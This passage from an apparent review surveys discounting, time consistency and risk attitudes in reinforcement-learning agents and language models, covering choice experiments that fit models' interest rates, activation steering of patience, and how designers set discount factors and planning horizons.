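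An agent can also learn how to weight its discount factors. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that combines ten factors with weights that depend on its current state. It did three grid-world tasks in a row: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a jackpot before it disappeared and then collecting smaller rewards. Its total reward stayed between 36 and 40 out of 40 across ten seeds, close to the reward obtained with the best fixed factor for each task. But in the third task, the agent put most weight on factors that do worse when used alone in about half the runs.

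Weights that vary from state to state could easily break the condition for keeping a plan. But Samiei and colleagues train the weights to predict the undiscounted total reward, so the agent's underlying objective is consistent and the ten discount factors are only tools for estimating it. Their aim is different from giving an agent hyperbolic preferences, even though the networks are similar.

### Returning to the standard rules later on

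Moghimi and colleagues' agent needs a known final step. For endless tasks they study an agent that follows its original preferences up to step T and then switches to a fixed policy that is risk-neutral and discounts exponentially. The switch costs little if it comes late enough, for the same reason that risk aversion fades when an agent applies the entropic measure to a discounted total. For the entropic measure the loss is at most

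$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta^2 D_T^2}{8},\qquad D_T=\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}d(t)$$

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 0.18 if it switches at step 20 and at most 0.0003 if it switches at step 50.

The result is less helpful for the ordinary hyperbola, whose weights don't add up to a finite number. The switching scheme makes the sum finite by fixing the discount factor after step T at the value the hyperbola gives at that step. A later switch brings this factor closer to 1, so the sum of the remaining weights hardly shrinks. With k = 0.2 and the same β and rewards, the bound is 3.2 for a switch at step 100 and 3.1 for a switch at step 1,000. A steeper curve such as 1/(1 + 0.2t)² does satisfy the conditions, and its bound at step 100 is 0.002.

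Moghimi and colleagues say they intend the switch as analysis rather than a working method. It also doesn't cover every attitude to risk. An agent that maximises CVaR alone becomes indifferent once its running total is high enough, so it never becomes risk-neutral. If the objective also gives some weight to the average, the agent does become risk-neutral when rewards are positive, but the proof of the bound no longer applies.

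### Agents with assigned preferences

Moghimi and colleagues call their agent time-consistent because it stays faithful to the objective it had at the start. The mean-variance agent that accepts 4 when it could have 10 would meet that standard. An equilibrium agent would take the 10, and Lesmana and Pun call its plan consistent because no later self has reason to depart from it. The Atari results give no basis for choosing between these two standards. The static agent may also come close to meeting the second. Moghimi and colleagues' training algorithm updates each value using the action the agent itself would choose next. If the static agent differs only in its weights, it too learns to predict its own later choices, as a sophisticated agent does.

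The researchers wrote the discount function and the attitude to risk into the training objectives of the hyperbolic and risk-averse agents. The experiments therefore measure how agents behave under objectives that someone has chosen, and provide no evidence for or against Miller and Yampolskiy's prediction that an advanced agent whose utility function emerged unpredictably would be time-inconsistent.

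No trader tried to exploit any of these agents. In theory, the two-swap pump should fail against a precommitted agent, but the outcome for a static agent would depend on its training. If the trader had been part of the training environment, an agent that learns from its own later choices could learn that the first swap leads to the $8 fee, and refuse it. If the trader appeared only after training, the agent's values would not reflect the second offer, and it might well pay both fees. An experiment on exploitation would have to include both cases.

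## Choice tests on language models

Any attitude a language model has to delay or risk comes from its training, not from a discount function that someone wrote into it, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, as psychologists do with people. They offer the model a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, vary the amounts until it switches, and look for the discount rate that best fits the switching points. They may also reword the question, because if the rate changes with the wording, it reflects the prompt more than the model.

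### Interest rates fitted to choices

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum ranged from $100.10 to $105 for the one-month delay and from $111 to $250 for the five-year delay. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

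A model with a fixed interest rate would always take the $100 when the later sum is below some threshold and always wait when it is above. Fish and colleagues looked for the rate whose threshold best fits the model's choices. They also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if its choices switch cleanly at the threshold and lower if they are mixed. To check the models' arithmetic, the researchers told 15 of them which interest rate the user wanted and offered sums close to the threshold. The models chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time.

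Across all four delays, the fitted rates run from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates for single delays are more informative about the shape of the discount function:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability, all delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
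| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

An exponential discounter has the same discount rate at every delay, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate falls as the delay grows. GPT-5's rate is close to constant. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the only one of the 16 models whose rate falls with each increase in delay. In 12 of the 16, the rate is higher at five years than at one year, though often by too little to mean much.

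Even Gemini's rates don't fit a hyperbola well. With continuous compounding, a hyperbola with k = 0.125 per year gives rates of 12.4, 12.1, 11.8 and 9.7 per cent. These roughly match the measured rates at the three longer delays, but the first is only half the measured rate at one month. An exponential discounter with a rate of 9 per cent that also requires an extra $1.30 for any wait would have rates of 24.4, 11.5, 10.2 and 9.2 per cent, which are closer overall. The high one-month rate also involves very little money, since Gemini chooses to wait a month for about $102.10 and GPT-5 for about $100.45.

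Fish and colleagues suggest that a fixed cost of this kind may explain the high one-month rates, and mention the hyperbolic discounting proposed by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) in *Utility Engineering* as an alternative. Gemini's explanations fit a fixed cost. In one of 20 trials it chose $100 now over $105 in a month, and wrote that the payer might default and that $5 wasn't worth the trouble of keeping track of the payment. Both reasons, risk and effort, would apply even to an agent with no impatience.

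### How large a reversal these rates would allow

A discount rate that falls with delay is not a preference reversal, because the model gives all its answers from the same date. The model's preferences would reverse only if it measured delay from the date of each question and always applied the same rates.

At the rates fitted to Claude 4.5 Haiku, $100 now is worth as much as $102.99 in six months or $104.50 in a year. Given a choice between $100 in six months and $102 in a year, the model would plan to wait for the $102, because the two are worth $97.09 and $97.61 today. Six months later it would take the $100, because the $102 would then be worth $99.04. The same reversal would occur for any later payment between $101.46 and $102.99. For GPT-5, the range is only from $102.12 to $102.63.

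A trader using the two-swap pump could therefore charge Haiku less than $1.50 in total, compared with the $8.90 that the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 per day paid. The Haiku figure is uncertain because it depends on a difference of 1.5 percentage points between two fitted rates whose reliability scores are below 0.9. It also assumes that the model ranks two future payments by comparing each with money today. *EconEvals* can't test this assumption because its earlier payment is always immediate. A choice between $100 in six months and a larger sum in twelve months would test it.

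### Different prompts, different rates

Fish and colleagues tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The names had no significant effect on the fitted rate, and the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of its variation. But a name is a small change to a prompt, and larger changes can make a model look much less coherent.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including the same version of GPT-4o. The prompt lists eight choices at once. The later payment is always 20 cents in four weeks, and the earlier one, due in one week, falls from 20 cents to 13 over the list. The model has to reply with only the number of the question at which it would first choose the later payment. GPT-4o's replies were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare it to a random number generator. Its reliability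 at one month was 0.94 in *EconEvals*, where it faced one choice at a time and had to explain its answer.

The list is also too coarse to tell patient models apart. An extra cent on 19 cents for waiting three more weeks is a return of about 89 per cent a year, far above any rate in the table. If those rates carried over to cents, every model should switch at the second question. One DeepSeek model switched only at the seventh, where it gave up 14 cents for 20. Its stated reason was that smaller differences weren't worth the wait, so here too there may be a fixed cost of waiting.

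Mazyaki and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model would become more patient if told to be future-oriented and less patient if told to be present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest difference the list could measure. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Some other models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

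Smaller models also look less patient than those in *EconEvals*. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. They report hyperbolic discount rates for language models between an eighth and a third of the human rate of about 0.013 per day. At the human rate, $100 now is worth as much as $139 in 30 days, compared with $105 to $113 at the models' rates. These models are therefore much more patient than people, but even their lowest premium for waiting a month, about $5, is more than twice the premium required by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the least patient model in *EconEvals* at this delay.

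Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a similar gap with a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In their prompt, a user offered one sum now or another later asks for advice in a few words. The delays run from an hour to ten years, and the later sum from 1 to 100 times the earlier one. On average over the delays, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the earlier one before the model recommended waiting. An exponential discounter at 5 per cent a year would require an average ratio of about 1.13 on the same choices.

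Qwen3-32B had to answer briefly with its reasoning mode off, while the models in *EconEvals* could write out the interest calculation. This may explain part of the gap, but allowing a model to reason doesn't always make it more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that with step-by-step reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter model became more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model became unusually patient.

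### A model that wants less for a longer wait

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found an odder difference between two models of these sizes, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on. They varied both the extra delay d and the premium r, which is the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the earlier one. They then fitted the probability of choosing the later reward:

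$$P_{\text{later}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_d d+b_p r)}}$$

The model is indifferent when b₀ + b_d d + b_p r is zero, so the fit gives the premium required at each delay. An agent that discounts the future requires a larger premium for a longer delay. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted premium falls as the delay grows, so it is smaller for a ten-week delay than for a one-week delay. The premium for Qwen3-8B rises with the delay, as expected, although the model hardly discounts short delays.

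The fit can't show whether Qwen3-8B discounts exponentially or hyperbolically, because its formula assumes that the required premium grows linearly with the delay, which is close to assuming hyperbolic discounting. When the earlier reward is immediate, an agent with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kd) needs a premium of exactly kd for a delay d, while an exponential discounter's premium would curve upwards.

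One of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces suggests that its answers might be unstable. The model had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, or say that it was indifferent. It calculated that $100 invested at a realistic rate would grow to $100.05 by tomorrow, and concluded that the $105 was better. It then considered a rate of 5 per cent a day, dismissed it as unrealistic, argued that money today is worth more, and answered that it was indifferent. Taken literally, this answer implies a discount rate of 5 per cent a day, which the model had dismissed.

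The reasoning and the answer can also disagree. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, its reasoning ended with the decision to answer "Indifferent" because it can't receive money, but it then chose the $30. Both traces show that a model's reasoning may be a poor guide to the preference its answer reveals. Neither shows a reversal over time, since each belongs to a single decision.

### Deadlines

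Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. They wrote 960 prompts about an investment that pays either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. If the prompt sets a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so the right choice doesn't depend on how patient the model is.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model without a reasoning mode, chose the sum that would arrive too late in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced this to the order of the options rather than random guessing. A model that always picks the option in a certain position will choose the late sum half the time if that sum appears there in half the cases. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

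Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the order changed. A researcher who tested only that case might conclude that the model had a coherent attitude to time.

Of the 30 models tested, only the leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away. An agent that fails this test may abandon a long task or miss its deadline even if it discounts the future exponentially.

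### Changing a model's patience from inside

Two of these studies also looked inside the network for its attitude to time. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mráz and Shenk took 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, and subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from those for the long-term ones. They could then add the resulting direction to Qwen3-32B's activations, or subtract it from them, while the model wrote its answer.

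Adding the direction made the model more patient about money, though the questions used to find it had not involved choices between sums of money. At the strongest setting, the average multiple of the earlier sum that the model needed in order to wait fell from 2.67 to 1.12. Subtracting the direction raised it to 8.34. For a ten-year delay, the model needed more than 56 times as much with the direction subtracted as with it added. The true ratio may be larger, because the model with the direction subtracted refused every offer, including 100 times the earlier sum. Adding a random direction of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent pattern.

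A new exponential discount rate alone cannot explain the change. If the two settings differed only in that rate, a 56-fold difference at ten years would shrink to about 3 per cent at 30 days and 10 per cent at 90. But across the 12 delays, half of them no longer than 30 days, the median difference was almost fivefold. Steering therefore affected the model's choices about short waits far more than a change of rate would. Using this method to adjust an agent's patience could also change the shape of its discount function.

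Mráz and Shenk warn that the direction may represent more than a time horizon, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and short-term ones more urgent. The strongest setting was also a large intervention, at 36 to 63 per cent of the activations' normal size. On a travel-planning test, moderate steering towards the long term slightly improved the model's plans, but the strongest setting made them worse.

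Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the choice more precisely in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model represents the time horizon on a continuous scale, from seconds to centuries, and converts it into a preference for one option or the other at the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's. They could read the preference most accurately at layer 26 (99.2 per cent), but steering worked best a few layers earlier, raising the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times at layer 22. A layer where researchers can read a preference from the activations may therefore be the wrong place to change it.

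### Risk attitudes

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether language models are risk-averse. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds. With reasoning switched on, the model nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff, as a risk-neutral agent would. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models and found that all of them were risk-averse, to different degrees.

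Buchanan and Foster describe each option as an investment with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. In one example, the choice is between an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and an expected return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. A mean-variance investor, who values each option at its expected return minus a/2 times its variance, prefers the safer option if a is above about 4.7.

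The model has to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, so it cannot reason first. This could explain much of the disagreement with Tak and colleagues. The wording probably matters too. A gamble with stated odds encourages the model to calculate the average payoff, while a question about an investment portfolio may lead it to draw on the cautious advice in personal finance books.

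Having a model answer with a single token makes its preferences easier to measure. A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits determines the odds of choosing one token over the other. Buchanan and Foster read the strength of a preference directly from these scores when a model's internals are public, and estimate it from repeated choices when they are not. They also trained one model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

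Risk aversion of this kind is not itself inconsistent. Whether it would make a model change its plan depends on how the model treats gambles with several stages. A single choice between two investments can't show this. A test would need to have the model choose once before part of the uncertainty is resolved and again afterwards.

### Cycles and unstable prices

The studies agree more closely about preference cycles. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings of investments were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle in the largest models they tested, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

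A trader who can search for cycles may be able to exploit a model even if its rate of cycles is low. A set of 100 outcomes contains 161,700 triples, so a rate of 1 per cent would still leave about 1,600 cycles. Many of these might involve outcomes that the model ranks almost equally, in which case the trader could charge only a small fee.

Tak and colleagues tested whether several families of language models comply with four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The models complied more often when they could reason before answering. Telling a model to act out an emotion lowered its compliance slightly but could change its risk attitude drastically. For example, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to act afraid.

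A trader may find it easier to exploit a model's sensitivity to how options are presented. Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position in a list could change the value a model gave it, and that adding a third option worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. Suppose a model scores investment B 0.3 higher than investment A, but adds 0.5 to whichever is listed first. It will choose whichever comes first. A trader who controls the order could reverse it repeatedly and charge a small fee each time the model switches. Buchanan and Foster point out that such effects change the choice only when the model is close to indifferent, which limits the fee.

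The prices that models put on objects reveal a more serious weakness. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B did the opposite, setting a lower price to sell an object than to buy it, and they found similar results in other reasoning models. An agent that acted on these prices would buy an object from a trader, sell it back for less, and be ready to buy it again. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name a fair price instead of looking after their own interests. They asked for the two prices separately and made no trades, so a model that could see both transactions might notice the loss.

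### Asking again when the day comes

All these experiments asked the model to choose from the standpoint of a single date, and none involved real trades. To observe a preference reversal, a researcher would have to offer the model a choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, then offer the same choice again on day 30. The researcher could simulate the delay by changing the date in the prompt, as long as nothing else in the prompt gave the model a reason to choose differently.

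The result might depend on whether the model can see its earlier decision. In a new conversation it would see only a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, so it would have to measure the delay from that point. *EconEvals* suggests that most models would wait in both cases, since a return of 10 per cent for one day is far more than they required, so a smaller premium would make a better test. If the model could read its earlier decision, it might follow that decision because it was in the text, and look like a precommitted agent without having a stable discount function.

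It is also unclear whose preferences these tests measure. In *EconEvals* the model chooses for a user, and in the steering experiment it advises one. A cautious adviser that is not itself impatient may still recommend taking the money now because the user could need it. Mazyaki and colleagues asked models what they would prefer, but some models often declined to answer. When asked how it had reached its choice, one model replied that it had no preferences and no use for money, and had modelled what people commonly do.

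The role a model is given can also affect its patience. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told that they were living through a national disaster. The money was hypothetical, so their answers had no consequences for them. An agent with a real budget and a long task would face consequences, and it might also have explicit instructions about how to weigh them. When Fish and colleagues stated the user's interest rate, nearly every model followed it almost perfectly, so the rates they measured apply mainly when nobody has told the model how patient to be.

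## How designers set planning horizons and attitudes to risk

Most designers of reinforcement-learning systems set an agent's patience with a single number, γ, and keep the default of risk neutrality.

### From a discount factor to a number of steps

With a constant γ, the weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). *POMRL* (2022) and other works on planning call this the effective planning horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100, though a single reward 500 steps away has a weight of only 0.007.

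The length of a planning horizon in real time depends on how often the agent acts. A horizon of 100 steps is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and about four days for an agent that acts once an hour. A designer who halves the length of a step has to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.995 to keep the same preferences. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that even a small change near 1, from 0.990 to 0.991, raises the value of a constant, endless reward by more than 10 per cent.

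The "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measure a model's ability rather than how much it values future rewards. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. An agent that weighs all future rewards equally can still fail at any task longer than a few minutes, and a very capable agent can be impatient.

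### Training with a shorter horizon than the real one

A designer can train an agent with one discount factor and judge it with another. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) studies the effect of training with a factor γ lower than the factor γ_e that the task specifies.

One benefit of a lower discount factor γ is less noise. Suppose an action raises the next reward by 1, and every reward also varies at random with a variance of 1. The discounted total then has a variance of about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.9, so the agent with the higher γ needs nearly ten times as many attempts to detect the same improvement. But a lower γ also makes delayed benefits harder to detect. If the improvement came 50 steps later, it would have a weight of 0.005 at γ = 0.9, and the agent would hardly ever find it.

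For a standard form of temporal-difference learning, Amit and colleagues prove that lowering γ has exactly the same effect as keeping γ_e, slightly rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty on large value estimates:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\,\hat V(s)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

With γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. Penalties of this kind, called regularisers, stop a learning system from fitting chance patterns in its data. In experiments on small, randomly generated grids with γ_e = 0.99, a lower training factor made the value estimates more accurate when the agent had little data. It helped less when the data covered the states unevenly, since the penalty barely affects states that the agent rarely visits. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well, so in simple tasks a designer could keep the intended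 discount factor and use that penalty to reduce the noise.

A shorter horizon can also protect an agent from errors in its model of the world. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning over a horizon shorter than the true one can produce a better policy. This is because a longer horizon allows a kind of overfitting. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one under some possible model, so the planner is more likely to pick a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that the number of policies that could be best seems to grow gradually with γ, and that the best γ for planning is intermediate and rises as the model improves. If the model is exact, a shorter horizon saves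 computation but cannot improve the plan and may worsen it.

The training factor can also change which behaviour is best, and a higher factor does not always favour the more patient choice. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². If the left branch gives 8 immediately, the agent goes right for any γ between 0.2 and 0.8, and left if γ is lower or higher. A designer who cares about the undiscounted total wants the 8, because the right branch adds up to zero. An agent trained at γ = 0.7 values the right branch at 10.5 and takes it, so it consistently pursues the wrong objective even though it never reverses a preference.

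### Language-model agents

Language models are mostly trained without discounting. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. Each action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, so the total reward is finite even without discounting. In many systems the only reward comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

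Under that scheme, a γ below 1 penalizes length. A γ of 0.999 per step would make an agent look patient in a video game, but applied per token it would make a model strongly favor short answers. Success would be worth 0.37 at the first token of a 1,000-token answer and 0.007 at the first token of a 5,000-token answer.

Agents that use tools take turns, each of which may contain many tokens, and some designers discount by the turn. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested this on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications in which an agent has to carry out requests such as changing alarms. Their method runs the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each additional check it passes. They trained models of three sizes with and without discounting and measured the share of tasks each completed:

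| Model size | γ = 0.95 per turn | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion parameters | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The results are averages of three training runs. The discounted runs varied considerably, so the difference for the smallest model may be noise, but the other two differences are large. Ma and colleagues attribute them to what they call a length tax. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the first turn of a successful attempt gets 63 per cent of the final reward if the attempt takes 10 turns, and 23 per cent if it takes 30. Among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest nearly always gets the most credit, so the model learns to take fewer turns. At the two smaller sizes, the discounted agents took 9 and 20 per cent fewer turns than agents trained with GRPO, a common method that gives every turn of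 an attempt the same credit. They lost most on the medium and hard tasks, which need more turns.

Designers sometimes want an agent to finish in few turns. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lowering the discount factor γ pushed the model towards binary search, which needs about 5.6 turns. Extra guesses serve no purpose in this game, whereas many of the extra turns in AppWorld are needed to do the task. Developers who use GRPO tend to make agents efficient by adjusting the maximum number of turns rather than γ.

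*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) is another exception to γ = 1. It discounts rewards turn by turn so that credit depends on the order of events. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten written reasoning. Its main comparison includes only discounted settings that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, so it can't show how often discounting lowers accuracy. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, a smaller γ reliably shortened the answers but could make them less accurate.

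An agent trained with γ = 1 and a hard limit on episode length has a fixed lifetime, so its objective is time-consistent. But training doesn't reward the agent for anything that happens after the episode, such as whether the code it wrote still works a month later, unless the designer finds a way to include that in the final score.

The standard objective is also the expected total, so training is risk-neutral about reward. Risk attitude makes little difference when the reward can only be 1 or 0, because any agent that prefers a higher chance of success ranks its options the same way. With partial credit, it can change which option an agent chooses. In a worked example from Ma and colleagues, an attempt that passes two of three checks scores 0.333 and a complete success scores 1.5. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 0.333 and a 30 per cent chance of 1.5, with nothing if it fails.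 A risk-neutral agent values the gamble at 0.45 and takes it. An agent with square-root utility gets 0.58 from the certain score and an expected 0.37 from the gamble, so it takes the certain score and leaves the task unfinished.

Most of this evidence comes from research papers on fairly small open models. The companies behind the strongest commercial models generally publish the results of capability and safety tests, but not the discount factors, episode limits or risk terms they used in training. Many of them probably use γ = 1, as is common elsewhere, but outsiders can't check. Research papers don't always justify their choices either. Ma and colleagues note that GiGPO, a rival method, was given a discount factor of 0.95 without tests of alternatives. In their own tests, removing the discount raised GiGPO's score with the largest model from 57 to 74 per cent. Even with a published γ,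 we could infer little about how a trained model chooses between $100 now and $110 later, since γ governs credit for tokens or turns within an episode, not the model's advice about money.

### When a moving window does no harm

Many controllers for robots and industrial plants plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first action, and then plan again from the new position. This is called model predictive control. Game-playing programs that search a limited number of moves ahead work in much the same way. Replanning lets the agent correct for surprises and for errors in its model. But its horizon moves forward each time it replans, as it does for the agent that is offered rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on and waits forever.

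Discounting within the window can prevent this. If that agent applies γ = 0.9 within its two-step window, it still waits at the first two steps, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 is more than 0.50 and 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675 is more than 0.667. At the third step it takes the 0.75, because waiting is worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. An exponential discounter with an unlimited horizon would choose the same offer.

Looking one offer further ahead happened to be enough for that agent to find the best one. At the fork with the delayed loss, a two-step window would include the 50 but not the −50. A more general remedy is to add an estimate of the value of everything after the window. A chess program does this when it scores the last position it reaches by who seems to be winning. If the estimate were exact, planning two steps ahead would give the same choice as planning to the end, because the estimate would include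 the value of the best continuation. If the estimate is rough, a longer window helps because the error comes later and is discounted more.

How far ahead an agent needs to plan also depends on its environment. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and dynamics that limit how much an agent with an accurate model can lose by planning over too short a horizon. A thermostat can use a short window because today's setting hardly affects next week's temperature. An agent that can use up a stock of fuel needs a longer window, unless its estimate of what follows the window includes the value of the remaining fuel.

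### The other choices and their costs

| Design choice | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Finite totals without discounting, and no reversals | The designer must know the end date, and the agent ignores everything after it |
| Discount factor that depends on the situation | Fits preferences that no single γ can represent, without reversals | Many more numbers to specify |
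| Binding the agent to its initial objective | No abandoned plans, whatever the discount function or risk measure | Needs a clock and sometimes a running total, and preserves outdated preferences |
| Replanning at every step | Corrects surprises and model errors | Causes reversals if the objective is inconsistent |
| Risk measures applied step by step | Caution that doesn't fade, with consistent plans | Pessimism compounds, and the score depends on how the designer divides time into steps |

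The second row is due to Pitis, who asked which objectives a rational agent could have if nobody assumed a constant γ from the start. He used seven axioms, including those of expected utility and a requirement that the agent's preferences over plans be the same just before and just after it acts. They lead to the rule

$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big]$$

The value of taking action a in state s and then following plan Π is an immediate reward plus a discounted future value, as usual, but the discount factor Γ may vary with the state and the action. It may exceed 1 for some states and actions, provided the agent discounts in the long run. The agent doesn't reverse its preferences, because a plan that is better from the next step onwards always gives a higher present value.

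Pitis illustrates the need for this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80 and walking one step first is worth 70. From the high path, going down as fast as possible is worth 70 and walking one step first is worth 60.

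No single discount factor γ fits these numbers. At γ = 0.9, each step on the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −20. Each step on the high path must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. The true values are 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path, so both the amounts and their order are wrong. Changing γ does not correct the order, because the high path is worth 10 less than the middle path for every γ. The numbers do fit if each path has its own discount factor, with a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 for the middle path, and a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 for the high path.

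Pitis proves that for any discount factor γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value, but this function may misrank all the other policies. An agent that hasn't found the best policy, as is normal in a difficult task, could then improve by its own measure while getting worse by the designer's.

### One agent and several principals

An agent may have to serve people who discount at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, introduces the problem with one person who has two aims. Each day the person can play, which is worth 0.5 and matters mostly today (γ = 0.5), or work, which is worth 0.3 and matters almost as much tomorrow (γ = 0.9). Adding the two values together gives:

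| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent adds up the values the same way tomorrow, it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose the combined preferences must satisfy expected utility theory, stay consistent over time, be indifferent whenever every principal is indifferent, and give every principal some influence. If the principals' discount factors can differ, no reward that ignores history meets these conditions. To see why, suppose the first principal is indifferent between two policies and the second is not. The agent's ranking of them can then depend only on the second principal's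 preferences, so the agent has to discount as the second principal does. The same argument with the roles exchanged forces it to discount as the first principal does, which is impossible when their discount factors differ.

The agent can keep to its plan by storing a weight for each principal and multiplying it by that principal's discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but putting off work would lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned. This requires only one extra number per principal, which takes less memory than storing the whole history.

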